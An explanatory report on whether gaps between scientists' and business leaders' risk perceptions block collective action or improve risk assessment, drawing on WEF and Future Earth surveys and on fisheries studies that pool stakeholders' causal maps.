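# Differences in risk perception between scientists and business leaders: do they improve risk assessment or block collective action?

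## The question and the two arguments

Risk perception is a person's or group's judgement of how likely and how harmful an event is. Scientists and business leaders (the executives and owners who decide for firms) often judge the same hazard differently. Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed nineteen senior managers of a major British chemical company and compared their answers with earlier surveys of the public and of toxicologists, the scientists who study poisons. The managers thought the risks of most chemicals quite small. Members of the British toxicologists' society rated the risks higher, and a group of Canadian citizens rated them far higher than the managers did. Nineteen managers from one company cannot represent business leaders in general. The managers' views also resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government and differed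 from those of toxicologists at universities, so the split was not exactly between science and business.

A national regulator can require a chemical company to act, whatever its managers believe, but no global authority has that power over climate change or species loss. Protection from these risks depends on collective action, in which several parties take costly steps that protect all of them, though each would prefer the others to take them. In two surveys, scientists rated most global risks as more likely than business leaders did. Garschagen, Wood and colleagues (2020) then asked, in *Too Big to Ignore*, whether such differences are "mainly a concern" or also "have practical value" because they can lead to more robust risk assessments.

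A risk assessment, unlike a perception, is a documented estimate of likelihood and harm that follows a stated method and can support decisions. It is robust if it omits few serious hazards and its conclusions hold under different assumptions. Garschagen and colleagues gave reasons for both answers to their question but did not weigh them against each other.

### The obstruction argument

The worry that differences block joint action has four premises:

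1. How likely and how harmful a party believes a risk to be drives what it does about that risk.
2. Global risks need costly steps from many parties, in different countries and industries.
3. Those parties will not act together without shared urgency, that is, unless they agree that the risk calls for action now.
4. Scientists and business leaders do not share that urgency.

It follows that the difference between scientists' and business leaders' perceptions of risk delays or prevents collective action. This argument depends mostly on the premise about shared urgency. Future Earth, the international research network that surveyed the scientists, holds that different parts of society will not act together until they perceive the risks in the same way.

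Field research gives this premise partial support. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people who share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system come to limit their own use of it. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) lists ten attributes of resources and users that make such self-government more likely. One is a common understanding of how the resource works and how each user's actions affect the others. Ostrom thought agreement would be extremely difficult without it. But users can share an understanding of how a fishery works and still differ in how alarmed they are about it. Her list also favours resources small enough for users to know their boundaries, which does not describe a global risk.

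Ostrom also set out the calculation that each user faces. Let *D* be the benefit a user expects under new rules minus the benefit under the old ones. Against it stand three costs: devising and agreeing on the rules (*C1*), changing one's own practices (*C2*), and monitoring and maintaining the system over time (*C3*). A user gains from the change only if

*D* > *C1* + *C2* + *C3*.

Risk perception affects the firm's decision through *D*. Suppose that a firm would lose 100 million euros in a disaster, that a new rule would prevent the disaster entirely, and that the three costs come to 15 million. The rule is then worth it to the firm if the chance of disaster is above 15 percent. If the firm puts that chance at 10 percent and scientists put it at 20, the disagreement keeps the firm from supporting the rule. If the firm puts it at 20 percent and scientists at 40, the disagreement doesn't affect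 the decision, because both estimates are above 15 percent. If the costs were 50 million, the firm would not support the rule even if it accepted the scientists' estimate of 40 percent.

Collective action also doesn't require everyone to agree. In Ostrom's account, a group can adopt new rules once every member of one sufficient coalition stands to gain more than they lose. The size of that coalition depends on how the group decides, since a majority vote needs fewer convinced members than a requirement of unanimity. Rules are harder to enforce, though, when many people expect to lose from them. Garschagen and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much shared perception is enough to start collective action. Even if all parties fully agreed about a danger, each would still have a reason to leave the others to deal with it.

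### The robustness argument

The case for the value of differences also has four premises:

1. No single group holds all the evidence about a global risk.
2. Scientists and business leaders each see evidence that the other group lacks.
3. Each group can therefore name hazards and consequences that the other overlooks.
4. The two groups make different errors, some of which cancel when an assessor combines their estimates.

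An assessment that draws on both groups should then leave out less and make fewer errors. Garschagen and colleagues argue that the world "cannot rely on a single community" to appraise global risks, and they want the appraisal to be legitimate as well as accurate. Future Earth adds that vulnerability to hazards varies with location, income, age and other circumstances. This is a reason to expect people in different positions to know different things.

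Differences between scientists and business leaders can improve a risk assessment in two separate ways, by making the list of hazards more complete and by making the estimates more accurate. The list improves if one group knows of a hazard that the other missed and the assessor listens. Accuracy depends on how the groups' errors relate. When one estimate is too high and the other too low, they bracket the truth, and a value between them can then be closer than either. If both groups rely on the same faulty data, their errors are correlated, and combining the estimates does not remove the error they share.

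In *Risk*, a guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1989) wrote that a reporter covering an environmental accident finds that no one person has the whole story and that experts tend to exaggerate how central their own part of it is. One remedy is to consult experts with backgrounds as different as possible. Because the available experts may all have the same limits, Fischhoff also recommended checklists and diagrams that trace an accident from its causes to its consequences. These tools weaken the robustness argument to some degree because they can reveal an omission without a second group, but they cannot supply a fact that only the second group knows.

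### Six things that a gap can be

Both arguments treat the difference between the groups as a single quantity. Fischhoff observed that few controversies about risk concern only its size, and that the risk is often a side issue that people use to argue about who benefits or who holds power. The statement that a scientist is more worried than an executive can reflect any of at least six differences between them. A dam with a suspected fault can illustrate all six.

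1. A different probability. Engineers put the chance that the dam will fail within ten years at 5 percent, and its owner puts it at 1 percent. This bears on both arguments: an assessor can combine the two numbers, and the lower one may keep the owner from acting.
2. A different view of the harm. The owner counts the lost turbines, while a biologist also counts the fish downstream. Again both arguments apply. The biologist's longer list improves the assessment, and the owner's shorter one makes repair look less pressing.
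3. A different exposure, meaning how much a party would itself lose if the event happened, as distinct from how likely it thinks the event is. The owner has insurance and the village below the dam has none. This affects the obstruction argument; there is no disagreement about the dam for an assessor to combine.
4. A different cost of acting. Two owners of similar dams agree about the danger, but one can lower the water cheaply and the other would lose a season's sales of electricity. Only the obstruction argument is at stake.
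5. A different standard of proof. Engineer and owner both think it 30 percent likely that a crack is spreading. The engineer would act on that, and the owner wants near certainty first. The main effect is delay, though a demanding reader can also improve an assessment by finding its weak assumptions.
6. A public statement that does not match private belief. The owner's staff privately estimate 5 percent while the press office calls failure a remote possibility. This damages the assessment, which now includes a number that nobody believes, and it delays action over a disagreement that does not exist.

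People who are exposed to different risks can appear to disagree about how likely those risks are. In January 2020, two rankings of risks circulated at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. The Forum's panel of experts from business, government and civil society named extreme weather, failure to act on climate change and natural disasters as the most likely global risks. Chief executives surveyed by the consultancy PwC named overregulation, trade conflicts and uncertain economic growth. Christopher Michaelson, in The World (2020), compared fourteen years of both rankings and concluded that business leaders think in economic terms first and ethical terms second. He also cautioned that the two surveys used different questions, which weakens his conclusion considerably. PwC asked executives about threats to the growth of their own firms. An executive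 could agree with the Forum's panel about how likely extreme weather is and still name regulation as the greater threat to the company.

Scientists also disagree among themselves about proof. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive toxicology*, found that toxicologists disagreed sharply about whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. When Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluating chemical risks*, gave British toxicologists the same summaries of animal studies, they disagreed considerably about how toxic the chemicals were. A difference in judgement therefore need not come from a difference in evidence, as the robustness argument assumes.

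Fischhoff noted that people with relevant information often withhold it to protect trade secrets or to avoid turning public opinion against their cause. An assessor cannot tell from a questionnaire alone whether a low rating reflects what the respondent believes.

The six kinds of difference also influence one another. For example, an owner who faces a large repair bill has a motive to believe that failure is unlikely, so a difference in cost can lead to a sincere difference in estimates of probability.

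### Why scientists and business leaders may judge differently

Early research on risk perception focused largely on differences between experts and the public. In *Perception of risk*, Slovic (1987) examined the judgements people make when asked to characterise and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies, and warned that well-intended policies may fail if policymakers do not understand those judgements. Psychologists found that experts' risk ratings tend to follow the expected number of deaths, while lay people also give weight to dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control. Two people can therefore agree on how many deaths to expect from a technology and still rate its risk differently.

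Business leaders fit neither group neatly, and studies of managers describe a third way of thinking. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared how executives treat risk with decision theory, in which a person weighs each possible outcome by its probability. They concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to estimates of probability. Managers attend more to the size of a possible loss, and their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets they focus on. They also distinguish sharply between taking a risk and gambling. Many believe that they can control a business risk after accepting it, and they see that control as the difference between the two. Shapira's later book, *Risk Taking*, likewise found that corporate managers consistently depart from what classical theory prescribes.

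This complicates the premise that perception drives action. If executives give little weight to probability, persuading them that a disaster is twice as likely may change their decisions less than showing them how large the loss would be. Executives may also rate a hazard as less of a risk than scientists do because they expect to manage it, while scientists assume that present trends continue. Outside business, too, people who rate a natural hazard as a high risk sometimes choose not to prepare for it.

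Scientists' employers may affect their risk perception as much as their profession does. Slovic and colleagues found that British toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. Scientists who already hold such views may be drawn to industry, those in industry may learn facts about chemicals in use that academics do not encounter, or they may be rewarded for favourable opinions. The difference supports the robustness argument only if the second explanation is at least partly true. Garschagen and colleagues left similar questions open for global risks, including whether firms discount the future more heavily than scientists do and whether one group's perception is more accurate.

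### How both arguments can be true

The obstruction argument is about whether and when parties act, while the robustness argument is about the quality of an estimate. A single disagreement can affect both the estimate and the action. Garschagen and colleagues wanted many perspectives in an assessment but feared that these could become a "cacophony" that impedes action. They proposed that scientists, business leaders and policymakers produce assessments and study possible futures together, so that their differences inform a common plan.

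Such work takes time. Suppose the engineers, who put the chance of the dam's failure at 5 percent, and the owner, who puts it at 1 percent, spend two years on a joint study while the reservoir stays full. The engineers contribute measurements of the rock, the owner contributes maintenance records, and they settle on 3 percent, which is closer to the truth than either starting figure. If lowering the water is worth the cost whenever the chance of failure is above half a percent, both original estimates already justified it, and the two-year delay added danger without changing the decision. If it is worth the cost only above 2 percent, the joint estimate gives the owner a reason to lower the water, which the owner's original estimate did not.

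## Two global surveys that measured the gap

In the autumn of 2019, the World Economic Forum (WEF) and Future Earth asked different groups of people about the same thirty risks. The WEF had by then surveyed its panel for about fifteen years for its annual report on global risks. Future Earth gave most of the WEF's questions to scientists who study global change (planet-wide changes in natural and human systems). The claim of a global gap between scientists and business leaders is based on this comparison and one repeat in 2021.

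### Who answered, and what they answered

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) draws on a survey that 1,047 people answered between 5 September and 22 October 2019. Garschagen and colleagues give the survey's size as over 1,000, but the Forum's averages come from only the 718 people who rated both the likelihood and the impact of at least one risk. Of the respondents, 38 percent came from business, 21 percent from academia and 15 percent from government. Most of the others worked for non-governmental or international organisations. Some of the business respondents may not have been executives, since the Forum also invited members of the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body.

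Future Earth's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2020* (2020) covers a smaller group, just over 220 scientists from some 52 countries. To count as a scientist, a respondent needed a master's degree and at least a year's work in the field. A third came from the natural sciences, 27 percent from the social sciences and only 5 percent from health. Future Earth states on its project page, *Global Risks Scientists’ Perception survey*, that it did not design the survey to represent the whole field.

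For both groups, a global risk was an uncertain event or condition that could do significant harm to several countries or industries within ten years. Respondents scored the likelihood of each risk from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) and the severity of its impact on another five-point scale. The Forum asked about impact "at a global level", so in principle a respondent's own exposure should not affect the score. An executive whose factories stand on high ground should still give floods a high impact score if they would do great harm elsewhere.

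### The results of 2019

Environmental risks led both rankings. By likelihood, the top ten were:

| Rank | The Forum's respondents | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extreme weather | Extreme weather |
| 2 | Failure to act on climate change | Biodiversity loss |
| 3 | Natural disasters | Water crises |
| 4 | Biodiversity loss | Failure to act on climate change |
| 5 | Human-made environmental disasters | Failure of urban planning |
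| 6 | Data fraud or theft | Human-made environmental disasters |
| 7 | Cyberattacks | Involuntary migration |
| 8 | Water crises | Food crises |
| 9 | Failure of global governance | Asset bubbles |
| 10 | Asset bubbles | Illicit trade |

Six of the ten risks appear in both columns. Garschagen and colleagues emphasise that the two groups agreed on the ranking, which is true of the top risks. Further down, the scientists listed risks related to food, migration and cities, while the Forum's respondents listed computer crime.

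The larger difference was in the scores. Scientists rated the likelihood of global risks higher overall than the Forum's respondents did. They also scored the impact of every risk above 3, the middle of the scale, while the Forum's respondents scored the impact of several risks close to 3.

The impact scores are hard to compare because the two surveys labelled them differently. According to Garschagen and colleagues, a 4 meant "severe" on the Forum's scale and "major" on Future Earth's, while a 5 meant "catastrophic" on the Forum's and "severe" on Future Earth's. A risk that respondents considered severe but not catastrophic would therefore have scored 4 in the Forum's survey and 5 in Future Earth's. Garschagen and colleagues recounted all the scientists' 5s as 4s, and the scientists' average was still slightly higher. This recount lowers the scientists' scores as far as the mismatch could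 justify, so their higher average probably isn't due to the wording, though the true size of the difference is unknown.

The two surveys may also have used slightly different likelihood scales. Garschagen and colleagues call the scale identical in both surveys and list a word for each of its five points, but the World Economic Forum states that it put words only on the two ends, to avoid steering the answers. If only the scientists saw words for the points in between, this could have widened or narrowed the gap.

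### Separating business from the rest of the panel

Sixty-two percent of the Forum's panel worked outside business, and one respondent in five was an academic, so comparing scientists with the whole panel partly means comparing them with other academics. Garschagen and colleagues therefore used the data behind the Forum's 2019 report, which were a year older but could be split by sector. Overall, business respondents gave lower scores for both likelihood and impact than the rest of the panel. The gap between business respondents and Future Earth's scientists was even wider.

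This split is the paper's best evidence that the gap is related to business. Everyone on the panel answered the same questionnaire in the same survey, so different wording cannot explain why business respondents scored lower than the others. The evidence is weaker because the business scores come from an earlier survey than the scientists'. Garschagen and colleagues reply that the Forum's 2019 and 2020 reports were "surprisingly similar" in their respondents and findings.

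Suppose, for illustration, that business respondents give the thirty risks an average likelihood of 3.2, the rest of the panel 3.5 and the scientists 3.7. With business respondents making up 38 percent of the panel, the panel average is about 3.4. That is 0.3 below the scientists' average, while the business average is 0.5 below it. Comparing scientists with the whole panel therefore understates the difference between scientists and business respondents. But 0.2 of that 0.5 difference also exists between scientists and panelists outside business, so how executives think cannot explain that part.

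The split also means that the agreement on ranking is only partial. Climate Foresight's *Global Risks Report*, an article on the Forum's 2020 survey, reports that business leaders were the least likely of all respondents to put environmental concerns in their top ten. The Forum called this "a critical blind spot".

### The second round

Future Earth repeated the exercise with the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, and the research group Sustainability in the Digital Age. Future Earth's *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021) draws on survey responses from 219 scientists, collected between 16 June and 28 July 2021. The survey again used the Forum's own list of risks, which now had 35. This time the organisers also used the Forum's impact scale, which ran from "minimal" to "catastrophic" and was labelled only at its ends. This removed the worst flaw of the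 first round.

On average, the scientists scored 33 of the 35 risks higher than the Forum's respondents did for both likelihood and impact. The exceptions were prolonged economic stagnation and debt crises in large economies. The two groups again ranked the risks similarly. Their top five by likelihood were the same, in a different order: extreme weather, failure to act on climate change, human damage to the environment, biodiversity loss and infectious disease. Insurance News' *Contagious diseases, climate change 'key global risks'* gives the Forum respondents' top five.

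Future Earth calls the Forum's respondents "business and economic communities", which is too narrow. *Climate Action Failure Highlighted as Leading Global Risk by Both Scientists and Business Leaders* (Wynes, Garard and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same data, describes them more accurately as leaders from companies, governments and non-governmental organisations, with expertise mostly in business and economics. Future Earth compared the scientists with this mixed group and did not separate out its business members. The 2021 round therefore confirms that the scientists score higher than the Forum's panel, but it does not show whether business leaders differ from the rest of that panel.

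The two surveys were also taken at different times. According to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*, the Forum released its results, from more than 650 respondents, on 19 January 2021. Its panel had therefore answered months before the scientists did. When Future Earth asked the scientists how their view of overall risk had changed over the past year, 84 percent said it had increased. If the Forum's panel had answered in the summer of 2021, its scores might have been higher too.

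### Different beliefs or different scoring habits

When one group scores almost everything higher than another but ranks the items in nearly the same order, the two groups may simply be using the scale differently. For example, two people might both think a global food crisis is 40 percent likely within ten years, but one marks this as a 3 and the other as a 4.

Suppose that a person's score for risk *i* is

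*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = *b*<sub>*i*</sub> + *h*,

where *b*<sub>*i*</sub> depends on what the person believes about that risk, and *h* is a habit of marking high or low that applies to all risks alike. If scientists score every risk half a point higher than business leaders, the cause could be a half-point difference in every *b*<sub>*i*</sub> or in *h* alone. The scores fit both explanations equally well. A survey that asked for percentages would help to tell them apart, but neither organisation asked for any.

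A scoring habit cannot be the whole explanation, because a constant *h* raises or lowers all the scores together and does not change their order. In 2019 the two top tens by likelihood differed in four places, though some of those risks may have narrowly missed a top ten. In 2021 the gap was especially large for geophysical disasters, such as earthquakes, and for natural resource crises, but there was no gap for stagnation and debt. The 2019 results undermine one possible explanation for this pattern, that each group scores the risks in its own field higher. The scientists knew most about the environment and the Forum's respondents about economics, yet in 2019 the gap between business respondents and scientists was particularly wide for societal, geopolitical and economic risks.

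Wynes and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48 between the scientists' likelihood and impact scores in 2021, so the higher scores for likelihood and for impact are not two separate findings. They suggest that people may judge a danger more probable because they have heard a great deal about its victims. Alternatively, the definition of a global risk may create the link, because a larger event is more likely to harm several countries and so to count as global. On either explanation, a group that scores likelihood higher will tend to score impact higher as well.

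Scoring habits could therefore account for much of the gap, but these data don't show how much. If they accounted for all of it, the two groups would perceive the risks the same way. The gap would then not support the argument that a lack of urgency obstructs collective action, and an assessor would gain nothing by combining the two sets of scores.

### Too many environmental specialists?

The 2021 sample of scientists contained a disproportionate number of environmental experts, despite efforts to recruit from other fields. These experts might have rated environmental risks highly because they work on them. Wynes and colleagues tested this with a statistical model that accounted for each respondent's expertise and the average income in their country. Expertise did not significantly predict how a scientist rated environmental risks. Wynes and colleagues add that the Forum's panel, which knew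 more about economics, also put environmental risks near the top.

Because the test compares environmental specialists with other scientists in the same sample, it cannot detect a bias that the whole sample shares. The organisers recruited through their own networks, and some of the invited experts had nominated themselves. The response rate was 19 percent in Future Earth's groups, 21 percent in the International Science Council's groups and 4 percent in an observatory on the social effects of AI and digital technology. If worried scientists were more willing to fill in a questionnaire about global risks, the sample overstates the worry of scientists in every field. An excess of ecologists, however, does little to explain why the sample also scored terrorist attacks and cybersecurity failures higher than the Forum's panel did.

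### Infectious disease, months before the pandemic

Infectious disease, unlike most of the thirty risks, allows an early test of which group was more accurate, because both organisations ran their first-round surveys before COVID-19 was known.

The Forum's respondents placed the "rapid and massive spread of infectious diseases" tenth by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. The scientists placed it in neither top ten. Other groups did little better:

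- Business leaders answered a separate Forum survey on the risks of doing business. In 2020 infectious disease came second, after a jump of 28 places, according to *Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey* (2020). A year earlier it must have been thirtieth.
- Risk experts surveyed by the insurer AXA had pandemics in eighth place in 2019, when 23 percent of them named the risk. Olano (2020), in *Pandemic overtakes climate change as top risk*, reports that it rose to first place in 2020, with 56 percent.

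Scientists and the Forum's panel thus made the same omission, so their errors were correlated. The scientists ranked the disease lower by impact than the panel did, though their actual scores for it may have been higher, since they scored nearly everything higher. An assessor who had the Forum's ranking in late 2019 would have found no reason in the scientists' ranking to pay more attention to epidemics. Both groups probably had too few people who knew the subject. Only one scientist in twenty came from the health sciences, and the Forum's breakdown of its panel's expertise has no category for health.

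It is less clear how serious the mistake was. One event cannot prove a probability wrong, so someone who in 2019 put the chance of a pandemic within ten years at 20 percent may have judged well. A pandemic should also rank below extreme weather by likelihood, because extreme weather strikes somewhere every year. The low ranking by impact is harder to excuse, since impact meant the harm an outbreak would do if it happened.

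Both groups quickly changed their minds about infectious disease. In the 2021 surveys, the Forum's respondents ranked it first by impact, while the scientists ranked it third by impact and fifth by likelihood. They may have corrected an error or merely followed the news. The same category had ranked second by impact in 2015, straight after the Ebola epidemic, according to StrategicRISK's *The COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk*, and then fell back. By the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it ranked 27th of 33 risks for the next two years.

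The written chapters of the Forum's reports gave the danger more weight than its panel did. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* (2021) lists earlier editions that had called for global cooperation on drug-resistant infections (2013), Ebola (2016), biological threats (2019) and overstretched health systems (2020). These chapters came closer to risk assessment than the panel's ranking of average scores, which records risk perception. Someone who read only the rankings in the 2020 edition would have missed them.

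### Risks that were missing from the list

The surveys better support another part of the robustness argument, that a second group can name hazards the first has overlooked. Future Earth asked the scientists which risks the Forum's list lacked, and in 2019 it received 173 answers. The recurring themes it lists include rising inequality, the erosion of trust and social cohesion, the decline of services such as schools and health care, and worsening mental health. The Forum's next list had entries for social cohesion, public infrastructure and mental health.

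Future Earth points out this match but does not claim that the Forum took the ideas from the scientists. The Forum also asks its own respondents to name missing issues and uses their answers to revise its list, so it may have found these issues independently.

Inequality is the more telling case, because scientists twice pointed out that it was missing from the World Economic Forum's list, and the Forum's own respondents later treated it as a serious risk. In 2021 it was again the risk that scientists most often said was missing, and 33 of them named it. The Forum had once covered part of it as income disparity, which its respondents ranked as the most likely global risk from 2012 to 2014, but the entry then disappeared. In the 2026 report inequality is a separate entry. Respondents ranked it seventh over both two and ten years and judged it the risk with the most connections to others.

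### Agreement on priorities without shared urgency

*Too Big to Ignore* shares four of its five authors with the paper by Wynes and colleagues, but the two papers differ sharply in emphasis. The first, from 2020, stressed that scientists and business leaders perceive risks differently. The second, from 2022, stressed that the two groups see much the same risks, although people often portray them as opponents. Wynes and colleagues point in particular to a question about dangers that the world could lock in within ten years and suffer from later. Scientists named failure to act on climate change more than three times as often as the next answer, biodiversity loss. The Forum's respondents also put climate inaction first.

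Even so, Wynes and colleagues conclude that the two groups "do not express a shared urgency" about climate change, and they call such urgency a key requirement for collective action. They cite the 2020 paper for this requirement, but Garschagen and colleagues had argued for it from earlier literature and had not tested it, so the citation adds no new evidence.

Whether the two groups share a sense of urgency depends on how urgency is defined. Future Earth treats a risk as urgent if a group scores it above that group's own average for both likelihood and impact. By this definition the groups almost completely agree: the scientists rated every environmental risk as urgent, and the Forum's respondents rated all of them as urgent except geophysical disasters. The groups differ only in their absolute scores. Neither survey included questions about how soon people should act or how much they should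 be willing to pay.

For some decisions, the ranking is enough. If a government and an industry both rank climate change first, they can agree to spend a fixed prevention budget on it first, even if they score the risk differently. But the ranking does not determine how large the budget should be. A business leader who gives the risk a lower score may want to spend less if they believe the danger is less likely, but not necessarily if they simply tend to give lower scores on a five-point scale.

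Wynes and colleagues ask why the world has responded so poorly to climate change if both groups consider it so important. In their answer, they hardly mention the gap in perception and instead cite the inertia of institutions, politics and infrastructure, a public that reacts little to rising temperatures or climate disasters, and lobbying by companies with an interest in fossil fuels. This counts against the obstruction argument, at least for climate change, because most of these obstacles would remain if every executive adopted the scientists' scores. Wynes and colleagues do give one reason to think that perception matters, which is that businesses that believe themselves more exposed to natural hazards invest more in adapting to them. But a firm that raises its own flood wall protects itself, so it has reason to do this whether or not others join in.

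### What the 2026 report can and cannot add

The Forum's survey has since changed. By the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), its charts showed the horizon and severity of risks. The January 2026 report used 1,302 responses, including 495 from business and 312 from academia, and 1,105 people rated the severity of at least one risk. According to the Forum's notes on method, they rated severity from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. They did not score the likelihood of each risk, but the survey did ask them to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

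The World Economic Forum finds "general alignment" between sectors. Over the next two years, every sector sees geoeconomic confrontation (the use of trade, sanctions and investment as weapons) and misinformation as key risks. Government and business are more concerned about an economic downturn. Over the next ten years, every sector ranks environmental risks highest, and academics also rank armed conflict between states tenth.

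The two groups agree here on rankings, as they largely did in 2019 and 2021. If business respondents had scored every risk half a point lower than academics, the two top tens would be identical. The 312 academics are also a different population from Future Earth's scientists, because the Forum recruits them through its own network and from any discipline. The 2026 figures therefore cannot show whether or how the old gap in perceived likelihood has changed. One of the Forum's newer questions could give a better indication of this if the answers were split by sector. Respondents describe the world's outlook on a scale from "calm" to "stormy", with each step defined by the risk of global catastrophe. Of all respondents, 57 percent chose one of the two worst descriptions for the next ten years.

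Future Earth announced in 2021 that it would survey scientists regularly, but no third paired survey appears to have followed. In May 2026, the project's page, Sustainability in the Digital Age's *Global Risks Perceptions Initiative*, still presented the 2021 report and the 2022 paper. The latest direct comparison of scientists with the Forum's panel is therefore five years old, and the latest one that separates business respondents from the rest of that panel uses answers from before the pandemic.

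## Pooling the judgement of fishers, managers and scientists

There was almost nothing to check the global surveys' scores against, so the surveys could not show whether combining scientists' and executives' judgements would make risk assessment more accurate. Fisheries allow a more direct test, because commercial fishers, weekend anglers and fisheries managers all form views about what makes a fish population grow or shrink, and scientists study the same population.

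### Causal maps of a pike fishery

*Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2020) pooled the views of 218 people about the northern pike, a freshwater predator, in Lower Saxony, Germany. Angling clubs there own or lease the fishing rights and decide for themselves whether to stock a lake with young fish or limit the catch. The participants were 135 ordinary anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers, who look after the clubs' waters. Seventeen fishery scientists did the same exercise, and their pooled answer was the benchmark.

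The lead author's dissertation, Aminpour Mohammadabadi (2020), *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*, reprints the study with its methods. At each workshop, before telling participants anything about pike, the researchers gave them all the same list of factors, such as spawning grounds, cormorants, angling pressure and the number of adult pike. Each person drew arrows from causes to effects and marked how strong each effect was. They could leave factors out or add their own. The researchers recorded each arrow as a number between −1 and +1, so −0.8 from cormorants to young pike would mean that more cormorants strongly reduce the number of young pike.

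Such a drawing, a fuzzy cognitive map, also works as a simple simulation. Every factor *i* has a value *c*<sub>*i*</sub> between 0 and 1, which the computer updates in steps:

*c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*k* + 1) = *f*[*c*<sub>*i*</sub>(*k*) + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *c*<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*) *A*<sub>*ji*</sub>].

Here *A*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the strength of the arrow from factor *j* to factor *i*, and *f* converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. To predict the effect of more angling, the researchers fix angling pressure at a higher value and repeat the step until the other factors settle. Two maps can therefore differ in their arrows or in their predictions.

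The researchers then pooled the maps by averaging each arrow's strength within each of the three groups, counting only the people who had drawn it, and taking the median of the three group averages. The pooled map resembled the scientists' map more than any single group's map did. Of all the strong arrows in either map, about 70 percent appeared in both, compared with 53 to 63 percent for the single groups' maps and about 30 percent for randomly generated maps. Across 10,000 simulated changes to the fishery, the pooled map's predictions were also the closest to the scientists' on average.

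The groups erred in different directions, as the robustness argument predicts. Compared with the scientists, anglers gave too much weight to angling pressure, while both kinds of manager gave too much to improving habitats.

However, the study measured agreement with scientists, not accuracy. It would count anything an angler knew about pike that the scientists had missed as an error, and it could not detect a mistake that everyone shared. Aminpour and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists' map may not be the best available science but reply that this limitation affects all the maps equally. That is true only if the scientists' mistakes do not favour one map over another.

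The participants also had some training in common with the scientists. German anglers must take a 30-hour course to get a licence, and 85 percent of the fisheries managers had completed a week's training in fisheries management. Executives have less training in common with climate scientists, so the executives' pooled view of climate risk might not come as close to the scientists' view.

### Why the groups came first

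The simplest method would have been to average all 218 maps together. But anglers made up 62 percent of the participants, so their views would have dominated the result. Suppose everyone draws an arrow from angling to adult pike, with an average strength of 0.9 among anglers, 0.3 among club managers and 0.2 among fisheries managers. The average over all 218 people is then about 0.66, while the median of the three group averages is 0.3.

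Aminpour Mohammadabadi compares five ways of pooling judgements. An error of 1 equals the distance between the scientists' map and the map furthest from it, and an overall score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method of pooling | Error in structure | Error in predictions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average over all participants | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Group averages, then their mean | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
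| Group averages, then a weighted mean | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Group averages, then a geometric mean | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Group averages, then their median | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came from separating the groups, which raised the score from 0.36 to 0.56. Replacing the mean with the median added a further 0.09.

When the researchers took a single average across increasingly large random samples of participants, the error first fell and then rose. People in the same role talk to one another and read the same material, so in larger samples their shared beliefs, such as the importance of spawning grounds, outweighed more specialised knowledge. With two-stage pooling, the error kept falling as the sample grew.

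Similarly, an average over the Forum's whole panel weights each sector by its number of respondents, regardless of how much the sector knows.

Taking the median can omit hazards from a risk assessment, though. If only one of three groups draws an arrow, the other two count as zero, so the median is zero and the arrow disappears. This removes many idiosyncratic ideas about a pike lake, but in an assessment of global risks it could remove a hazard that only one group had noticed. An assessor who wants a complete list should therefore collect hazards from every group before pooling any numbers.

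### Adding commercial fishers

In *The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems* (2021), Aminpour, Gray and colleagues repeated the exercise with the Massachusetts striped bass fishery. According to the version in Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, which predates the journal's revisions, 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers drew their maps online. They had to include five factors, such as commercial fishing and water temperature, and chose the rest themselves.

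Recreational fishers focused on social influences, commercial fishers on biology, and managers on regulation. The researchers pooled the maps in the same two stages, then asked eight fisheries experts to judge the three group maps and the pooled map without knowing which was which. The experts scored the causal links and the predictions on seven-point scales, and the researchers converted the scores to percentages.

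| Map | Causal links | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| All three groups pooled | 65% | 75% |

The pooled map scored highest even though two of the three groups in it had scored well below the managers. The experts judged about 20 percent of its contents to be superfluous or missing, compared with 32 to 55 percent for the single groups. Because the participants had chosen most of the factors, this result bears on how complete a list is. The German study could hardly test that because it used a ready-made list.

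The sample of 32 people was small and expert opinion was again the measure of success, so Aminpour and colleagues added a second test to the published paper. They generated virtual groups at random from the distribution of the participants' maps and compared them with an existing ecosystem model of the fishery. More diverse groups did better on this test too. The ecosystem model is also the work of scientists, but it doesn't depend on how eight experts reacted to a diagram.

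Fisheries research has sometimes used weaker benchmarks. Jones, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder diversity matters*, analysed how 172 recreational anglers and 38 professional guides in South Florida rated the fishing for bonefish, a coastal species, from 1975 to 2015. Measured against the average of all 210 respondents, the anglers' error was 1.9 percent and the guides' was 4.1 percent. But most respondents were anglers, so the anglers were bound to be close to that average. The guides, who spent about 200 more days a year on the water, reported a steeper decline, and this comparison cannot show whether they were wrong or better informed. Jones and colleagues note that the ratings match trends in other data for the region. They also cite an earlier study in which 33 varied members of angling clubs accurately described the size and make-up of a fish population, judged against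 measurements.

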